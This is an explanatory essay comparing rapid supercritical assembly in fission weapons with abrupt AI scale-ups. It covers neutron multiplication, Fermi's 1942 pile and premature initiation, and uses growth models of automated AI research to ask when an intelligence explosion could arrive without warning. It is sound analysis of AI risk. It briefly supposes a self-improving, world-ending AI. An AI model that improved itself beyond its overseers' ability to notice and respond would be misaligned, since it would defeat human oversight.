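# Rapid supercritical assembly in fission weapons as an analogy for abrupt AI scale-ups

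## What is the nuclear comparison, and who has made it?

In nuclear physics, supercritical assembly means taking fissile material from an arrangement in which a chain reaction dies out to one in which it grows. Reactor crews do this slowly, while watching their instruments. A fission weapon does it so quickly that there is no gradual rise in neutron activity to warn an observer that the threshold is close. As an analogy for artificial intelligence (AI), rapid supercritical assembly represents the worry that a developer could expand its AI effort so much, and so suddenly, that AI research became self-sustaining before anyone had measured a warning sign. Nuclear comparisons for thinking machines are older than the AI industry, but almost all published ones involve reactors rather than weapons.

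### Fission and the chain reaction

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, typically uranium or plutonium, into lighter pieces. A neutron that strikes the nucleus can trigger the split, which releases energy and, on average, two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape the material, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. If the rest cause further fissions, and those cause more, the result is a chain reaction.

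Whether the chain lasts depends on the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. If k is 0.5, 100 fissions lead to 50 in the next round, then 25, and the chain soon ends. If k is 2, the same 100 fissions lead to more than 100,000 in the tenth round after the start. The material is subcritical when k is below 1, critical when k is exactly 1 (the chain holds steady), and supercritical when k is above 1. Nothing about an individual fission changes at the threshold. Adding uranium raises k because a neutron has more chances to hit a nucleus before it escapes.

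How fast the reaction grows also depends on the generation time, the average time from one fission to the next. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, come out at the moment of fission. A small fraction, called delayed neutrons, come out seconds or even minutes later, when the fission fragments decay.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes how delayed neutrons slowed the first reactor, then called a "pile", which Enrico Fermi's team started up at the University of Chicago in December 1942. On Yudkowsky's figures, the pile had a k of 1.0006, and delayed neutrons made up 0.6 percent of the total. Without them, k would have been 0.9946, below the threshold. The reaction therefore depended on the delayed neutrons to grow, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Had k been 1.0006 on prompt neutrons alone, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of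 a second. A doubling at that k takes about 1,150 generations either way, so the delayed neutrons made the average generation more than a thousand times longer, stretching it from roughly a ten-thousandth of a second to roughly a tenth.

### The AI terms

The AI counterpart of the runaway chain reaction is an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. In the paper's account, AI systems take over more of AI research and so add to effective research labour, the combined work of people and AI systems measured in equivalent human researchers. The added labour produces better AI systems, which then add more labour. The paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so the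 idea is no longer fringe, but *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a field still divided over whether such an explosion is possible.

The loop uses computing power, or compute, in two ways. Developers use training compute to produce a model, in runs that can last three months or more, and inference compute to run the finished model. With more inference compute, they can run more copies or let each copy work longer on a problem.

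AI agents are systems that pursue a task through many steps, using software tools. According to Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, research agents are beginning to write and debug code, propose experiments, analyse results and reproduce papers.

Growth models summarise the strength of the loop in a parameter r, the returns to research effort. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, software quality A grows as dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is effective research labour, λ measures how well extra labour turns into progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The parameter r is the ratio λ/β. With research fully automated, they assume that E rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A increases over time if r is above 1 and decreases if it is below 1. This threshold differs from the one for k, because software still improves exponentially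 at a constant rate when r is 1, whereas a neutron population stays constant when k is 1.

### From Turing's pile to Fermi's

Alan Turing made the earliest well-known version of the comparison in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), while answering an objection he took from the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On that view, an idea put into a machine draws some response and then dies away, which Turing likened to a neutron entering an atomic pile of less than critical size. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would probably keep growing until it destroyed the pile. Most human minds seemed to him subcritical, producing on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, but in a few supercritical minds a single idea could lead to a whole theory. Turing left open whether a machine could be made supercritical,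 and he acknowledged the limits of the analogy, calling such passages "recitations tending to produce belief".

In Turing's pile, ideas multiply inside one mind. The loop that matters for AI research came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The word "explosion" is the only possible nuclear reference in the passage. Good also did not say explicitly that the process repeats. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the repetition implicit, and counts as recursive self-improvement even those cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out.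 Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow does not allow for these subcritical cases.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, connected AI self-improvement to the chain reaction in Fermi's pile. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, used Fermi's experiment as a warning against extrapolation. The post was part of a long online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later collected as a book. Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach a k of 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. A builder without the theory would have had no reason to expect layer 57 to behave very differently from layer 56, but a k of 0.9994 and a k of 1.0006 lead to completely different outcomes. In Yudkowsky's account, the calculation did more to keep Chicago safe than the instruments did, although the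 instruments also gave some warning as the team withdrew the last control rod in steps.

Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact even then, for a good reason. Fission repeats the same event, but nobody can repeatedly apply the same improvement to the same line of code. Each round of self-improvement needs a new invention, so there is no reason to expect the smooth, calculable exponential growth of a uranium pile. He still thought one could ask, at a very coarse level, what an AI's average multiplication factor was.

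Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he turned the comparison into a classification, where k is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", the extra thinking power gained by using thinking power to build better brains or programs.

- With k below 1 the outcome is a fizzle. If each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing, the returns from reinvestment shrink quickly and life goes on much as before.
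- With k slightly above 1 he spoke of combustion. The world economy, full of clever people reinvesting what they produce, has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and on this view AI would gradually raise that growth rate.
- With prompt k far above 1 comes the explosion. Here an AI can reinvest its gains on short timescales, for instance by rewriting its own software or getting hold of more existing hardware, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

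Prompt neutrons thus correspond to improvements an AI can use at once, and delayed neutrons to improvements that need construction work. Chan and colleagues make much the same distinction without mentioning neutrons. They concentrate on software because a developer can put an improved model back to work almost immediately, while better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction. In a footnote to his report, Yudkowsky disclaims any argument by analogy; he wanted a simple process to start from. The disclaimer is fair, because each of his scenarios rests on an argument from computer science, economics or human evolution, and the strength of those arguments doesn't depend on how reactors behave.

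In 2021 Yudkowsky relied more heavily on the numbers in a reply to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to develop more gradually. Christiano had argued that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that even in simple models of a self-improvement loop, there is a huge gap between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. He said the mediocre system might well come first, but perhaps only by a month, or an hour.

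His claim is correct for neutrons. After 10,000 generations, or about a second of prompt fission in a pile like Fermi's, a population with a k of 1.001 has grown some 22,000-fold, and one with a k of 0.999 has shrunk by about the same factor. After ten generations, however, the two populations differ by only 2 percent. In AI, how much it matters whether the equivalent of k is just above or just below 1 therefore depends on how many rounds of improvement fit into the period one cares about, and a round that includes a months-long training run is slow.

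The most accessible version, and the most recent from this school, is *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an entry in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It argues against taking comfort in smooth trends, such as the evaluation group METR's curve for the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The multiplication factor also rises smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, yet a little more of the same material greatly changes the outcome. The entry calls this a "threshold effect". Its evidence that intelligence has such thresholds is the human brain, which is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and built to much the same plan. That is a single case, and the entry acknowledges that nobody knows which change in the brain mattered or how far today's AI systems are from anything similar. It also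 says that the book's main argument doesn't depend on a threshold, though the existence of one would mean people have to act sooner.

Burtsev has since formalized the vocabulary in a model. He defines a ratio, how strongly AI capability feeds back into AI research divided by how quickly further progress gets harder, and calls the system supercritical when the ratio is above 1. In his model, a system can cross that threshold before any acceleration is visible. This is close to the worry about missing warnings, but the crossing doesn't have to be sudden.

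### The pile and the weapon

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, written for the research project AI Impacts, distinguished two kinds of nuclear abruptness that are easy to confuse. One is the historical jump in explosive power for a given weight. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT; by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent, and by 1960 the ratio was 5 million. The other is how a single pile goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive as someone adds material to it.

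Grace attributed the historical jump to a change of energy source. Chemical explosives also work by chain reactions, but nuclear reactions release energy on a vastly larger scale, and nothing in nature falls in between. She saw no obvious counterpart to that in AI. The need for a critical mass ruled out small, feeble nuclear weapons, but it did not cause the jump. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear detonation, so even steady progress over that period would have equalled about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The sudden arrival of nuclear weapons is therefore no reason to expect AI to arrive suddenly, and only the behaviour of the single pile is relevant to self-sustaining AI research.

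She wrote that past critical mass the reaction runs much faster than the human actions that assembled it. That is true of a system that is supercritical on prompt neutrons alone, but it was not true of the 1942 pile. Its reaction rate doubled every two minutes, and Fermi let it run for 28 minutes before shutting it down.

From Turing on, these writers were concerned with where a threshold lies and how much its two sides differ. Those who had a real pile in mind meant Fermi's, which his team brought to criticality gradually, adding layers and then withdrawing a control rod inch by inch. A weapon also raises the question of how quickly k rises compared with how quickly the neutron count can respond and an observer can read it. Yudkowsky came closest to this question in 2013, in a short paragraph on weapons that put their k at perhaps 2.3, but he was interested in how far above 1 k gets and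 did not discuss how little an observer would see as it rose. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons that focuses on the lack of warning, though the idea is obvious enough that someone may well have posted it on a forum.

For AI, a fast approach would mean a scale-up, a large, rapid increase in what a developer puts into the loop. The developer could give a training run far more compute than any before it, or run a very large number of copies of an existing model on research at once. It could also give its researchers a new generation of model, much more capable than the last, possibly months before the public sees it.

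## Why does a slow approach to criticality give warning when a weapon gives none?

Below the threshold every chain dies out, but a detector beside the uranium still counts neutrons. Groh (2004), in *Supplement to Chapter 9 of Reactor Physics Fundamentals*, a training text for reactor operators, notes that fission doesn't stop when k falls below 1. A few nuclei are always splitting spontaneously, cosmic rays bring in more neutrons, and each of these neutrons can start a short chain. As k approaches 1 the chains get longer, so the detector counts more neutrons even though the neutron background hasn't changed. Someone who adds material slowly can work out from the rising count where the threshold lies.

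### How subcritical material amplifies stray neutrons

Suppose that one stray neutron enters the material. On average it leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that, then k³. The total, including the original neutron, is

M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + ...

Multiplying both sides by k gives the same series without its first term, so M − kM = 1, and therefore

M = 1/(1 − k).

Physicists call this amplification subcritical multiplication. The formula holds only for k below 1, because when k is 1 or more the terms never shrink and the sum grows without limit.

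A steady source of neutrons gives the same sum. At any moment the material contains the newest batch from the source, k descendants for each neutron in the previous batch, k² for each neutron in the batch before that, and so on. The neutron level therefore settles at M times the source.

M is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99, and 1,000 when k is 0.999. Most of the rise comes late, because raising k from 0 to 0.9 increases the count tenfold and raising it from 0.9 to 0.999 increases it another hundredfold. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), part of a handbook for reactor operators, explains that, by the same rule, the count doubles each time the operators halve the remaining distance to criticality. In the handbook's example, the count goes from 42 to 83 per second as k rises from 0.9901 to 0.9950.

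The count also takes time to reach its new level. If a steady source starts in material that contains no neutrons, the level after n generations is (1 − k^n)/(1 − k) times the source. This approaches M times the source only once k^n is small, which takes longer the closer k is to 1.

| k | Final level (times the source) | Level after 10 generations | Generations to reach 90% of the final level |
|---|---|---|---|
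| 0.9 | 10 | 6.5 | about 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.6 | about 230 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9.96 | about 2,300 |
| 1.001 | no limit | 10.05 | never settles |

After ten generations, the levels for a k of 0.999 and a k of 1.001 are almost the same, although the first is safe and the second is a growing chain reaction. After 1,000 generations, they are 632 and 1,717 times the source. An observer near the threshold therefore gets a large signal only by holding the arrangement still and waiting.

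### Finding the critical point in advance

A count that climbs towards infinity is hard to extrapolate, but its inverse is easier because 1/M equals 1 − k, which falls to zero at the critical point. Experimenters therefore plot the inverse of the count against whatever they are changing, such as the amount of fuel or the position of a control rod (which absorbs neutrons, so k rises as the operators pull it out). They then extend the line to zero to find where the threshold should be.

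Operators don't need to know k or the strength of the source to do this. They divide a reference count, taken before they start, by each later count, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) explains. The unknown source strength cancels out, and the ratio still reaches zero at the same place. The first three columns below come from the handbook's worked example. The last column shows where a straight line through each reading and the one before it would reach zero.

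| Rod withdrawn (inches) | Count per second | Reference count ÷ count | Predicted critical point (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.000 | – |
| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.0 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.3 |

The handbook's own answer, from the whole plot, is about 13 inches. What strikes me as remarkable

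 is how early that answer appears. By four inches the count has risen by only a third, and the line already points to 13. The first two readings, on the other hand, point to 22 inches, because the rod's first two inches changed k much less than the later ones did. An operator who trusted that first line and pulled the rod most of the way to 22 inches would have gone straight through the critical point.

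Early predictions are poor in practice too. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021), a history of wartime measurements at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, notes that uncertainties at low multiplication are often large even today, and that predictions improve as multiplication rises. The method also assumes that the source, the detector and the distance between them stay the same, because changing any of these alters the count without altering k. Students in a reactor course at BME (2020), a technical university in Budapest, therefore recalculate after every addition of fuel and add only a small fraction of the predicted amount.

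### Fermi's pile

The inverse plot comes from Fermi's work on the 1942 pile, which his group built after measuring a series of test piles. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, counted about 90 piles that physicists in six countries built between 1939 and the end of 1946, roughly 60 of them American. Fermi's early test piles gave a k of 0.87 and then 0.918, and by the autumn of 1942 the figure was close to 1.04. Physicists often quoted such values for an imaginary pile of unlimited size, from which no neutron could escape, so a k above 1 meant that a large enough pile would become critical, not that the test pile itself was.

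The remaining unknown was how large the pile had to be, and the original design overestimated it. Smyth reports in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the US government released in 1945, that the pile went critical when only partly complete, which showed that the multiplication factors calculated from the test piles had been too low. Underestimating these factors is more dangerous than overestimating them, because the pile goes critical sooner than the builders expect.

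Measurements during construction showed that Fermi's pile was approaching criticality. While the crews stacked graphite and uranium, they kept neutron-absorbing rods locked inside the pile. Once a day they took the rods out and measured the neutron activity. Fermi then divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count, plotted the result against the number of layers, and extended the falling curve to zero to predict the layer at which the pile would become critical. According to Reed, that layer was clear by late November. Hutchinson and colleagues also write that the plot "clearly predicted the layer". Smyth says the measurements were meant to ensure that the team didn't reach critical size inadvertently.

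This qualifies Yudkowsky's view that calculation did more than the instruments to keep Chicago safe. Fermi knew from theory that the inverse count would fall to zero, and without that knowledge he would have had no reason to draw the curve. But he used the counts to locate the threshold, which the calculation made before construction had misplaced.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) contains the best-known account of the start-up on 2 December. Two public information officers wrote the account in 1946, using interviews with more than a dozen people who were there and the recorder's trace of the neutron intensity. With the other rods out, Fermi had the physicist George Weil withdraw the last control rod in steps. At each step the counters clicked faster and the pen moved up the paper. After the first step, Fermi pointed to a spot on the graph and said the trace would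 level off there, and a few minutes later it did. According to the account, he also predicted every later movement correctly.

The team had to pause between pulls of the rod. On the figures given earlier, the average generation in the pile lasted roughly a tenth of a second, including delayed neutrons, so at a k of 0.999 the 2,300 generations in the first table would take nearly four minutes. Without these pauses, the pen would always have lagged behind the true state of the pile.

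In the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another foot and said that this time the trace would not level off. To check, he calculated the rate of rise each minute. Below criticality the rise slows as the count approaches its limit, whereas in a growing chain reaction the count increases by the same proportion every minute. When the proportion held steady, he declared the reaction self-sustaining.

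*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another entry in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calculates a 16,000-fold increase from the 28-minute run, with a doubling every two minutes. The calculation uses round numbers and assumes that the doubling continued throughout. The length of the run is also uncertain, because in the 1946 account the reaction starts at 3:25 and ends at 3:53, but the accepted official start time is now 3:36. Reed gives Fermi's estimate of the final power as about half a watt.

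Fermi also knew how much room he had left. The *Tale* puts prompt criticality, where the chain can grow without waiting for delayed neutrons, about 0.65 percent above ordinary criticality. With k at 1.0006, he had used less than a tenth of that margin. The *Tale* says that a reactor which crosses this threshold "explodes", but Reed points out that a reactor can't become a bomb, because its reaction is far too slow and the reactor would melt first. The margin still mattered in the middle of Chicago, because a reactor that crosses the threshold can destroy itself and kill people nearby.

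### Why a weapon shows no such rise

A fission weapon starts with its material well below criticality and takes it well above, generally by gun assembly or implosion. Gun assembly brings separate subcritical pieces together. Implosion squeezes subcritical material, which raises k because a neutron in denser material is more likely to hit a nucleus before it escapes.

Neutrons respond much faster than a weapon is assembled, so the speed of assembly doesn't explain the missing warning, as people often assume it does. One neutron generation in a weapon's metal lasts about ten billionths of a second, while assembly takes between millionths and thousandths of a second, depending on the method. That leaves time for at least hundreds of generations, and perhaps a hundred thousand in a slower assembly. With a plentiful supply of neutrons, the population would multiply as the weapon approached criticality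 much as it does in a reactor, though too fast for a human to follow.

A weapon usually gives no warning during assembly because no neutron has yet started a lasting chain. The background in suitable material is low enough that the average wait for a stray neutron to start one is long compared with the assembly. Until that happens, even a thousandfold multiplication produces nothing, because there are no neutrons to multiply. To use invented numbers, if neutrons capable of starting a lasting chain turned up at random about once a second, and the vulnerable part of the assembly took a hundredth of a second, about 99 attempts in 100 would finish before one turned up.

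The word "lasting" matters because k is an average. Even when k is somewhat above 1, a neutron may escape, or a nucleus may absorb it without splitting, and the chain it might have started ends. Many chains die this way in their first few generations, so the wait for a lasting chain is longer than the interval between stray neutrons.

By the time a chain takes hold, k is far above 1. At a k of 2, one neutron becomes more than a million billion in fifty generations. Each generation lasts ten billionths of a second, so all fifty take half a millionth of a second. Delayed neutrons don't help at this speed because they would appear seconds after the reaction had ended. According to *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017), prompt neutrons account for all of k in a bomb.

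Fermi's pile shows that an approach to criticality can be detected even with a low neutron background. According to Reed, the pile contained no artificial neutron source, and cosmic rays and spontaneous fission were enough to start it. The pile held tonnes of uranium, which produced more stray neutrons. Fermi's team also spent minutes at each setting, long enough for even rare events to add up to a usable count, so whether a background is too low depends on how long the approach lasts.

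### Thin Man and the cost of a higher background

In 1944 Los Alamos had to abandon Thin Man, a planned plutonium gun weapon, because its material produced too many stray neutrons. The laboratory's physicists had based their early expectations on tiny samples made with a particle accelerator, but the weapon's plutonium would come from reactors, and reactor plutonium contains more of an isotope that splits spontaneously at a high rate. Hutchinson and colleagues describe how comparing the two kinds of plutonium first led physicists to suspect this. Emilio Segrè's group confirmed it by measurement, and the result was the main reason for the laboratory's reorganisation that year.

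With so many strays, a chain would very probably have taken hold while the pieces were still coming together and k was only slightly above 1. Its energy would have pushed the material apart and ended the reaction before k rose much further, leaving a feeble explosion. Weapon physicists call this premature initiation, or predetonation, and its result a fizzle. (Yudkowsky uses "fizzle" differently, for a process in which k never reaches 1.) In the invented example above, a hundredfold increase in the background would cut the share of assemblies that finish undisturbed from 99 in 100 to about 37 in 100. Los Alamos turned to implosion for plutonium because it is much quicker than a gun and so leaves less time for a stray neutron to start a chain early.

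A higher neutron background would not give a usable warning in a weapon. With more stray neutrons to amplify, multiplication starts earlier in the assembly, but the chain still grows within millionths of a second, too fast for anyone to read an instrument and act. Stray neutrons would have ruined Thin Man in this way without warning anyone nearby.

### The programme had the warning

Before they assembled a weapon, the designers learned where criticality lay from calculations and slower experiments. Robert Serber, the physicist who lectured to new arrivals at Los Alamos in 1943, told them that the estimates of critical mass were still quite uncertain and that they would eventually need an "actual test". Through 1944 and 1945, as Hutchinson and colleagues recount, experimenters measured neutron multiplication with whatever material had reached the laboratory. Many of the arrangements were subcritical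 because there wasn't yet enough material to reach criticality. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, asked his staff to notify him at once of any serious change in the estimates.

Such measurements apply to a weapon because k depends on the material and its arrangement, not on how quickly the material was arranged. A laboratory can therefore locate the threshold through slow experiments and later cross it quickly. The measurements apply less directly when the fast process creates conditions that no slow experiment can reproduce. Nobody can hold metal on a bench at the density it reaches in an implosion, so the programme had to calculate that step using rules for how critical mass changes with density. Hutchinson and colleagues found one of these rules to be somewhat inaccurate by modern standards.

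This kind of knowledge can also have gaps. The *Tale* cites Castle Bravo, the 1954 American thermonuclear test that was three times as powerful as predicted because its designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert. Extrapolating the inverse count would not have revealed such a mistake, since it locates the point where k reaches 1 and can't detect new reactions that begin at much higher intensities. The *Tale* raises the same possibility for Fermi's pile. If some unknown effect had increased k as the intensity rose, his margin could have disappeared faster than anyone could respond. This didn't happen, and Fermi avoided many such complications by running the pile at very low power.

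People building a device can have warning of what it will do even if the device gives none as it assembles. Los Alamos had such warning from theory and earlier measurements. A group that assembled the same material quickly without either would have had no warning.

### Three conditions for a missed warning

For the device itself, the warning disappears under three conditions.

- **There is little activity to amplify.** The background must be so low that few chains, or none, start during the approach. This is always relative to time, since a background that gives no count in a thousandth of a second may give a good one over several minutes.
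- **One step spans the whole approach.** The system goes from well below the threshold to well above it without stopping where multiplication is large. At a k of 0.5 the count is only twice the source, so a person who goes from there to 1.5 in one move has seen almost nothing unusual beforehand. A pause helps only if it is long enough for the count to settle.
- **Growth is too fast for a response.** Once k is above 1, the reaction must reach a damaging level before anyone can read the instruments and act.

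A weapon meets all three, and Fermi's pile met none of them for practical purposes. Cases in between are more instructive. A reactor operator who pulls a rod slightly too far can pass the critical point in one step and miss the rise in neutron count that should have come before it. But if the reactor still depends on delayed neutrons, the count doubles over seconds or minutes, and the operator can put the rod back. This doubling comes after the crossing, so it isn't strictly a warning, but it leaves time to act. If the step carries the reactor past prompt criticality, the operator has no time to act, as happened in several fatal accidents.

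Slow growth can therefore make up for a step that was too large, but a plentiful neutron background can't offset fast growth, as Thin Man shows. Small steps are valuable mainly because they both let the experimenter measure below the threshold and limit how far above it a mistaken step can go.

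## What in AI would have to correspond for a scale-up to skip the warning?

A device reaches criticality without warning when it has little activity to amplify, a single step covers the whole approach to criticality, and the growth that follows is too fast for any response. To judge whether an AI scale-up could meet these conditions, we must first say what in AI corresponds to the uranium, the neutrons and the time between fissions. Two of the pairings below are published. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, took the term "generation time" from chain reactions, epidemics and population growth, and Yudkowsky proposed the return on cognitive reinvestment as the counterpart of k. The other pairings are inferences, as are the judgments of how well each pairing fits.

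| In fission | Nearest counterpart in AI | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material and its arrangement | How much of AI research AI can do, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find | Loose | AI progress changes both, whereas neutrons leave the uranium almost as it was |
| Neutrons | The current pace of AI progress | Loose | Improvements differ in size, so nobody can count them |
| k | How much further progress a given amount of progress makes possible | Close | Above 1 the pace rises, and below 1 it fades |
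| Generation time | The time for one trip round the improvement loop | Close | The role is the same, but AI might shorten its own loop |
| Assembly time | How long a scale-up takes | Loose | A scale-up need not raise k at all |
| Neutron background | Improvements that people make | Loose | These are plentiful and growing, not rare |
| The chance wait for a lasting chain | None | Missing | AI already takes part in AI research every day |

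The neutron count corresponds to the pace of progress, not to software quality. This removes the earlier mismatch between k and r, because the pace of progress stays constant when r is 1, just as the neutron count does when k is 1.

### One variable or two?

In the 2021 debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky suggested that the first world-ending AI might be the first system to exceed a "neutron multiplication factor" (k) of 1. A good objection is that a nuclear pile has two variables, whereas the simplest models of self-improvement have one. In a pile, the amount of uranium sets k, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially when k exceeds 1 but has no effect on k. In the simplest models of self-improvement, intelligence both does the improving and gets improved. On that view, a fire is a better comparison because its ability to spread depends on its current size, so a large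 flame can ignite a damp log that a match can't.

The amount of heat in a fire decides whether the reaction sustains itself, so adding heat can be enough to cross the threshold, whereas adding neutrons to a nuclear pile never is. If AI research behaves like a fire, running a million extra copies of a model might start self-sustaining progress, but if it behaves like a pile, the copies would only speed up whatever was already happening.

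The best reply is that one-variable models leave out the difference between capability and efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the research output that AI gets from a unit of compute on those tasks. The standard model adds all research labour into a single total. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. With the split, capability resembles the fissile material, and the amount of automated labour (efficiency multiplied by compute) resembles the neutrons. This comparison is an inference, since Tadepalli doesn't discuss piles.

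I think the reply only half works.

In Tadepalli's model, capability and efficiency both rise with the same underlying level of technology. The feedback loop therefore adds to what sustains it, as if fission produced new uranium. A burst of AI research might produce the improvements that later take AI past the threshold, whereas a burst of neutrons can't make a subcritical pile critical.

### Raising the pace without crossing the threshold

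The growth model introduced earlier separates the two effects:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

As before, A is software quality (here, how much research labour a fixed amount of compute supplies) and E is effective research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, and β is above 0. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g, which is the pace of progress:

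g = E^λ / A^β

Suppose a developer runs more copies, multiplying its labour E by x. Progress immediately speeds up by a factor of x^λ. If λ is 0.6, ten times the labour makes progress about four times as fast. But r doesn't change, because it equals λ/β, which doesn't depend on E.

What happens next depends on r. With research fully automated, E is proportional to A, so E = cA, where c depends on how much compute the copies have to run on. The pace is then c^λ × A^(λ−β). As software improves, the pace rises if λ > β (equivalently, r > 1) and falls if λ < β. More copies increase c, which multiplies the pace but doesn't change the exponent that decides whether it rises or falls. In this model, extra copies therefore act like extra neutrons rather than extra uranium, an inference that follows directly from the algebra.

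A burst of AI research may fade slowly, unlike a burst of neutrons in a subcritical pile. In an invented example, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, so r is 0.75, and software initially improves 2.7-fold a year. A tenfold increase in copies quadruples the pace, which then declines, returning to its starting value only after software has improved a thousandfold, a little under four years later. Without the extra copies, software would have improved about 16-fold in that time. A scale-up can therefore have enormous effects without crossing the threshold, and anyone looking for signs of an approaching threshold would find none, because k never changed.

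### What could move the threshold

Before full automation, only part of the research effort grows when AI improves. This can be written as E = H × A^θ, where E is research effort and A is AI capability. H is the effort supplied from outside the loop, by people and purchased compute, and it grows at a steady rate n. The exponent θ measures how strongly research effort responds to better AI, from 0 if AI does no research to 1 if AI does all of it.

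The pace holds steady when E^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, which means that λ(n + θg) = βg. Solving for g gives

g = rn / (1 − θr)

This is subcritical multiplication again, with k equal to θr. Outside effort alone would produce a pace of rn, and the loop amplifies it by 1/(1 − θr). If r is 1.25, the amplification is 2 when θ is 0.4 and 10 when θ is 0.72, and it has no limit once θ reaches 0.8. The inverse of the amplification falls to zero in a straight line as θ rises, the property that made Fermi's plot so useful. The derivation is an inference from the growth model, but the ratio Burtsev defined has much the same form.

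In this model, a scale-up can take AI research from subcritical to supercritical only if it raises θ, mainly by letting AI do tasks that previously had to wait for people. Buying more compute raises H instead.

Tadepalli treats automation in more detail. Research tasks complement each other, so tasks that only people can do eventually hold up everything else, however fast the rest goes. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and there are L human researchers, total research output can't exceed

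L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

even with unlimited compute. The parameter σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the ceiling is about six times what the human researchers could do alone when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90 percent.

Efficiency gains alone eventually run into this ceiling. Capability gains alone fail because they spread the same automated labour over more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates by itself only if efficiency and capability each improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. On his estimates, efficiency is the more likely obstacle. The stock of compute appears in neither condition, which supports comparing extra copies to neutrons. But the model leaves out the compute researchers need for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of it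 would stop the process.

The capability condition depends on how fast the human-only share of tasks shrinks as technology advances, not on how small that share already is. In the model, an explosion can happen even though AI never takes over every task. If a new generation of AI raised the automated share from 50 to 90 percent, the ceiling would rise about 60-fold, but the long-run condition would be no closer to being met unless later advances also removed human-only tasks faster. This suggests that a single jump in capability would be more like adding neutrons to a subcritical assembly than like adding uranium, which would bring the assembly closer to criticality.

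Tadepalli's condition describes where progress tends in the very long run, with automation still advancing. The formula with θ describes where the pace would settle if the degree of automation stayed fixed. A rise in automation therefore moves the formula's threshold without contradicting Tadepalli's condition. The formula is probably more useful for a warning that has to come within months or a few years, because the long run may arrive too late to matter.

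### Why the length of the loop matters

In the growth model, A reaches infinity at a finite date if r is above 1 and research is fully automated. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how much the result depends on improvements feeding back instantly. In practice the feedback takes time, because a developer has to design, train and test a better model before it can contribute to the next one.

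Suppose that each trip round the loop adds the square of A to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million. At three months a trip, this takes 15 months. Growth is faster than exponential, because A doubles on the first trip and grows 43-fold on the fourth, but A remains finite after any number of trips. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A² with t measured in trips, reaches infinity in three months, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

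A fixed loop time therefore rules out infinite growth in finite time, however large each improvement is. To reach infinity, the loops must shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, the whole infinite series ends after four years. But if the nth loop takes 1/n as long as the first, the total time has no limit and A never reaches infinity. When the loops shorten fast enough, A reaches infinity even if each loop adds only a fixed amount to it.

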